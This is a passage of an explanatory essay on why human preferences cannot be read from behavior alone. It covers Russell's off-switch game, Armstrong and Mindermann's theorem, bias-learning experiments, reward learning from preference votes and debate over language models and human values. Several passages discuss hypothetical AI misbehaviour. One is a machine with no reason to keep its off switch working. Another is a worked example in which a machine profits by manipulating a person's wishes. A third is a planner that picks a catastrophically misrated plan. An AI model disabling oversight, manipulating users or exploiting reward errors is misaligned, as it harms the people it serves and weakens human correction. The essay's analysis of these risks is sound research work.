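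A machine built to serve someone needs to know her preferences in order to satisfy them, though it can predict her behavior perfectly well without them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this purpose with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people treat something as having beliefs and desires because that helps them predict it.

The three diners' case differs from ordinary *underdetermination*, in which several incompatible theories fit the available data equally well. A million photographs fit the theory that people have noses until next Tuesday and none afterwards, yet AI systems learn faces because their training favors simpler patterns. For any two theories that disagree about what faces look like, some photograph, such as one taken after Tuesday, would also show which is wrong, whereas no behavior would distinguish the three diners.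 Evidence from inside their heads might, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player's decision procedure, but that goes beyond behavior alone.

Physics is a harder comparison. The complete history of the universe fits the usual explanation, in which laws act on a starting state, but it also fits a degenerate one with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists aren't troubled by this, which is a good reason to doubt that the mere existence of degenerate explanations proves much. The comparison fails when someone has to act on what they know. An engineer who knew the result of every possible experiment could build a bridge without choosing between the two explanations, but a machine that knew everything the diner would ever do would still have to choose between explanations of her behavior to decide whether to bring her cake.

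### What follows for Russell's machines

For a machine built on Russell's principles, the mirror image is the most awkward case. Suppose the machine gives equal probability to the pair people would accept and to its mirror image. An action worth +2 under one is worth −2 under the other, so every action is worth zero on average. Pressing the off switch means that the action was bad if the person is competent and good if she is reversed. Both explanations predict the press equally well, so the odds stay even, just as a press carried no information when the person erred half the time. The machine therefore has no reason either to disable the switch or to leave it alone.

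Russell's case for uncertainty works only if further evidence can reduce it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he notes that a robot in an assistance game is guaranteed not to leave people worse off on average only under certain assumptions about its prior. Nobody would deliberately choose a prior that gave equal probability to a reward function and its negative. If the prior puts 90 percent on the right one, the same action is worth 1.6 on average and the machine behaves sensibly. But the 90 percent stays the same however long the machine watches. If a designer reversed the odds, the machine would keep bringing fruit to a cake lover and interpret her complaints as thanks.

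Manipulation is a more realistic danger. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone a manipulative advertisement, observes that she buys the product and concludes that she likes it. But she might also have bought it because the advertisement overrode her wishes without changing them. In an appendix they show that a machine may gain by overriding her even if, by its own estimate, the new wish probably doesn't count. Suppose serving her original wishes is worth 10. The machine could instead give her a new wish that is easy to satisfy. Satisfying it would be worth 100, but her original wishes would then yield only 6. If the machine assigns a 5 percent chance to the new wish being what she truly wants, manipulating her has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7. Russell's complaint about social media algorithms is similar.

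Russell responded to the theorem in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible*. He agreed that people are irrational and said that machines would therefore have to model how people think. For example, the Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. He lost because he couldn't calculate the winning moves, and finding out what people can't calculate is a job for empirical psychology. Russell also wanted machines to allow for short-sightedness, temper and weakness of will, and for commitments that limit people's choices, such as his agreement to do the interview, which kept him from trading stocks on his phone during it.

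But Russell rejected the idea that preferences are impossible to recover from behavior. He said it was logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves and celebrating his wins. Russell thinks that this makes the word "preference" meaningless. He would instead assume "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under that assumption, someone who takes $1,000 over a lump of coal prefers the money.

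This concedes the theorem's main point. Armstrong and Mindermann call minimal rationality a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply it. Russell himself thought that he and Armstrong differed mainly in emphasis, and he is surely right that no designer needs to take the reversed Kasparov seriously.

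But excluding the reversed Kasparov excludes only the cake hater. The creature of habit has no preferences, so she never faces an obvious choice that she could get wrong. The fully rational diner gets every choice right, easy or hard, and if Lee Sedol was like her, he wanted exactly the moves he made. To exclude them, a designer has to add two assumptions that hardly anyone would object to: that people want things, and that a Go player cares more about winning than about particular moves.

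Psychology can supply many of the facts, but it relies on similar judgments. The social security experiment showed that the digits changed people's offers, and it takes a judgment, though an easy one, to say that they shouldn't have. Other judgments are harder. Slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list inconsistent preferences and adaptive ones among the features of "real(ish) humans", and someone has to decide whether a person whose tastes have adapted to her circumstances has made a mistake or changed her mind.

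A choice of dessert is one of the harder cases to interpret. Choosing between cake and fruit takes no calculation, so minimal rationality implies that a diner who picks cake wants cake. But if she is trying to lose weight, the same choice is a standard example of weakness of will, which Russell says machines must allow for. Knowing that she belongs to a gym doesn't settle the question, because she may have joined to lose weight or so that she could keep eating cake.

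## Supplying what behavior leaves out

Whether the diner's cake was a lapse depends on how people make mistakes. A designer could build in an assumption about that, but a wrong assumption can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but a machine that assumed people overvalue immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

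### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn a person's planner from data, which still required some assumptions. They assumed that she plans the same way across similar tasks and that her planner is fairly simple. Her behavior could still be explained by the mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible to get it, so they tried two ways of excluding that. In the first, they gave the machine her rewards for some tasks. It learned her planner from those tasks and used it to infer her rewards in others. In the second, they assumed she was close to rational. The machine started with a planner that imitated a perfect one, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fit her behavior.

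The experiment used simulated agents in place of people. They moved around a grid where seven squares added or subtracted points. One agent planned perfectly. The other five were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping, or overvalued immediate rewards. Each agent also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by planning with the reward function it had inferred.

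| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, assuming it is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

All five methods represented the planner with the same kind of neural network, which planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed no bias, the score for the perfect agent rose to 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 percent for the two successful learning methods. They concluded that the network's imprecision lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. This held for all six agents without noise, including the biased ones. But the exact planner scored 8.7 percent on two of the noisy agents and averaged 71.9 percent over all twelve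 agents, well below both learning methods.

The method in the bottom row was the best at predicting what the perfect agent would do after the researchers moved the walls. It got 72 percent of the moves right, against 64 percent for the method that assumed near-rationality. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so a developer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that inferred rewards worst.

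Later work suggests that modeling a person's biases correctly helps a machine learn her preferences. *Human irrationality* reports that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring her behavior and keeping the prior. But with the right model of her bias, a machine can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. For example, a walker who exaggerates small dangers makes detours that a calmer walker wouldn't, and each detour shows something she dislikes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which includes a study with real people, found that fitting the amount of noise to data from each kind of feedback improved what the machine learned, even when people's errors were systematic. It also found that overestimating people's rationality could make what the machine learned much less accurate.

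These methods work best where researchers already know what people want, as with the Minecraft houses. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned from routes through a grid may not describe how someone chooses what to eat.

### Measuring attention

Developers train chatbots partly by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The standard method treats the votes as a direct measure of how much better one answer is. If 73 percent choose answer A over answer B, the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the method gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two other influences on the vote:

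log-odds = η + β · Δ.

Δ is how much better A is than B on careful reflection. β is how much attention people pay to that difference (in the off-switch game, β measured noise). η is a default bias toward A, perhaps because A comes first or looks more familiar. Many combinations of the three values could then produce the same 73 percent.

| Explanation | Attention β | Default bias η | A's true advantage Δ |
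|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B are equally good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is better | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A is far better, but people barely notice | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default biases reproduces the votes exactly. Collecting more votes of the same kind only makes the 73 percent figure more precise.

Ruling out default biases would help a lot, because a majority for A would then mean that A is better, even if nobody knew by how much. Some defaults are easy to measure. Researchers can find out how much coming first helps A by showing B first to half the voters. A taste for short answers is harder to deal with. Xing treats a systematic preference for concise answers as a default that can distort the learned reward, but some people really do want short answers, and researchers can't tell from the votes whether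 a choice of the shorter answer reflects a bias or a real preference.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best answer, followed by B and then C. In a case that Xing works out, about 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 88 percent prefer B to C, perhaps because C's faults are easy to spot next to B. The standard method has to give each answer a single score, and B's large margin over C puts B first.

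No single list of scores can fit votes like these exactly. Xing looked for the same pattern in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. The part that no list of scores could fit made up 4.2 percent of the variation, while chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it might come from pooling different people's votes on different questions.

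*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows how to calculate how much such ambiguity matters. The machine keeps every reward function that fits the evidence and picks the option with the smallest worst-case error. In the 73 percent example, suppose attention is 1 and the default bias is between 0 and 2. A's true advantage is then between −1 and 1, and the safest estimate is 0, which could be off by as much as 1. If an experiment narrowed the default bias to between 0 and 0.5, the advantage would be between 0.5 and 1, and an estimate of 0.75 would be off by at most 0.25.

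Xing recommends recording more than the vote, such as how long people take to decide. The supporting data come from an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit) but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about the same shift in their choices as a full step in the true difference, although they may simply have looked longer at the bar they were about to choose.

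The experimenters had set the angles themselves, so they could check what a slow answer meant. But a slow choice between two essays might mean either that they are equally good or that one has a flaw that takes time to find. Xing does not test whether response times would improve a reward function learned from people's preferences. Response times probably would help in some cases, but they are still behavior, and they would not distinguish the three diners, who would all reach for the cake equally fast.

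### Looking inside the agent

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could go further. Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a case that, unlike the cake hater, could easily happen. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has four tens. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She can call by matching his bet, or fold and give up the hand. She may want the money, or she may want to take Bob home and think that letting him win would put him in a good mood.

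| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants to please Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice may call because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants Bob and expects to lose. Her earlier hands may not show which, since if she wants Bob, she could have played hard at first so that he would enjoy his final victory more. Asking her may not work either, because people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Armstrong concedes that Alice's choices would probably reveal more if she had more options, such as raising the bet, but points out that a more realistic game would also allow more motives and beliefs. A close friend could probably still guess what she wanted, relying on many assumptions about Alice and about how people flirt.

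In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong imagines reading her decision procedure. It estimates her chance of winning as

P = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

and calls if P is above 0.5. Here h₁ is an estimate based on the cards, h₂ is an estimate based on Bob's behavior, and a is the weight she gives to the cards. Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. If a is 0.9, P is about 0.91 and Alice calls because she expects to win. If a is 0.1, P is about 0.28, and she would call only if her procedure had a "less than" sign where the other has a "greater than" sign. That Alice is trying to lose. The two make the same call, but anyone who could read their procedures would see the difference.

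This works only if the reader knows what h₂ means. Suppose h₂ is low whenever Bob looks confident. The procedure looks the same whether Alice takes his confidence as a sign of good cards or of a bluff. In the first case, a low h₂ means that she expects to lose, and folding saves her money. In the second, it means that she expects to win, and by folding she loses on purpose.

Armstrong suggests watching how h₂ changes with experience. If it falls when a confident Bob turns out to have good cards and rises when he turns out to be bluffing, it is reasonable to interpret h₂ as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. Parts that learn badly are harder to interpret. In another of Armstrong's examples, Alice plays a word-guessing game, and her model of Bob's word associations gets worse after every round, so she might be failing on purpose. Finding that this model is part of a larger one, which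 she uses whenever she thinks about Bob, would suggest an honest mistake. Brain scans might provide some evidence of this kind about real people.

Somebody still has to judge which interpretation makes sense. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* proposes taking these judgments from people, who assess one another's rationality all the time and often agree, for instance that drinking makes people less rational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share some normative assumptions. A machine could look for people's judgments in their brains, or in signs of regret and surprise. It could also give some statements more weight than others, for example trusting what a sober, relaxed person says in private to a computer over what a worker with an insecure job says in front of the whole office.

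Knowing whether the diner later regrets the cake would help interpret her choice. If she regrets it every time, most people would call eating it a mistake. But people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, and to call the cake a mistake, someone has to decide that her regret the next morning counts for more than her enjoyment the night before.

### Values that people have to define

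Armstrong doubts that questions about human values always have a right answer. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. Whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars has an answer, even if nobody ever looks. It is less clear whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, because Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone knows what happened, so the answer depends on whether "beat" refers to the official result or to the rules. Armstrong thinks that learning human values is usually more like the football question. Researchers who believe that true values exist will respond to a strange result by trying to make their method more accurate, when they should ask whether it defines values well.

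Armstrong took a similar view in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, and denied that there is a "true essence of human value" to reach. People have pieces of preferences that fit the situations they know, and these pieces often contradict one another. The task is to extend them sensibly to new situations. Armstrong's favorite success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which its writers did not intend. Other extensions fail, and Armstrong thinks that finding out which ones work mostly requires experiment.

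In one test that Armstrong describes, an AI learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Then it meets a smiling face with "sad" on it. The training pictures fit both a rule about faces and a rule about words, so the AI has to notice that the two rules now give different answers and propose more than one interpretation. Most people would immediately go by the face. They would find it harder to choose for the diner, who may never have decided whether she would rather lose weight or eat cake. If she hasn't, better measurements of her brain won't reveal which she prefers.

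### Language models

Language models learn from a vast amount of writing in which people describe what they want and regret. Given the case of a dieter who ate cake, a model can draw on many accounts of broken diets to infer that she probably gave in to temptation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because writing is also behavior. Developers who rely on the model's answer are making a normative, though very reasonable, assumption that people mostly mean what they write.

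Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had made it much easier to specify a function that rates outcomes as people would. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had warned that this would be difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what people intend and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Developers could therefore ask a later model how good an outcome is and use its answers as the function.

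Barnett claimed only that such a function would be about as good as an ordinary person's judgment, and considered it unreasonable to demand more. That standard is fair for the burning building. The evidence was mostly everyday experience with GPT-4. Barnett gave no measured rate of agreement between its judgments and people's, but offered to make the prediction precise and bet on it. Even if GPT-4 always matched the majority, that would be little evidence about questions on which people are evenly divided.

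MIRI's researchers replied to such arguments that the hard part was always getting a machine to care about human values, and that understanding them would be easier. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's answers do not show that it cares, but maintained that MIRI had once treated both problems as hard. The two problems do differ, because a machine can understand people's values perfectly and still pursue something else. Unlike a machine with false beliefs about chemistry, which will make bad predictions, it need not be wrong about any fact.

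Even a machine that pursued the values it had learned might have problems that a face generator doesn't. Critics of Grace's comparison point out that people recognize faces almost perfectly, so they can catch nearly every mistake a generator makes, but they are much worse at recognizing a good future. A plan to reorganize a country's hospitals might look excellent and turn out badly ten years later, and a model that had learned from people's ratings would probably rate it highly too. When a task is very hard, it may also be easier to produce a plan that looks good than one that works.

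The critics' other objection is that a machine with a goal uses what it has learned to find the option with the highest score, whereas a face generator uses it to produce typical faces. Suppose a model rates 1,000 plans correctly except for one disastrous plan, which it rates far above the rest. Picking a plan at random would lead to the disaster one time in a thousand, but picking the highest-rated plan would lead to it every time. Early programs that altered a picture to raise an image classifier's score as far as possible had a similar problem. They produced nightmarish images, although the same classifiers did well on ordinary photographs.

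Grace's defenders answer that nobody has to build the machine that way. Image generators can use a classifier's score and still stay close to typical images, and a planner could do something similar. If it chose at random from the 100 highest-rated plans, the chance of disaster in the example would fall to 1 percent. It would also miss the best plan 99 percent of the time, which hardly matters for planning dinner but might matter a great deal for curing a disease. Typical plans also include people's usual mistakes, and Grace was hoping for a machine that would carry out her values better than she does.
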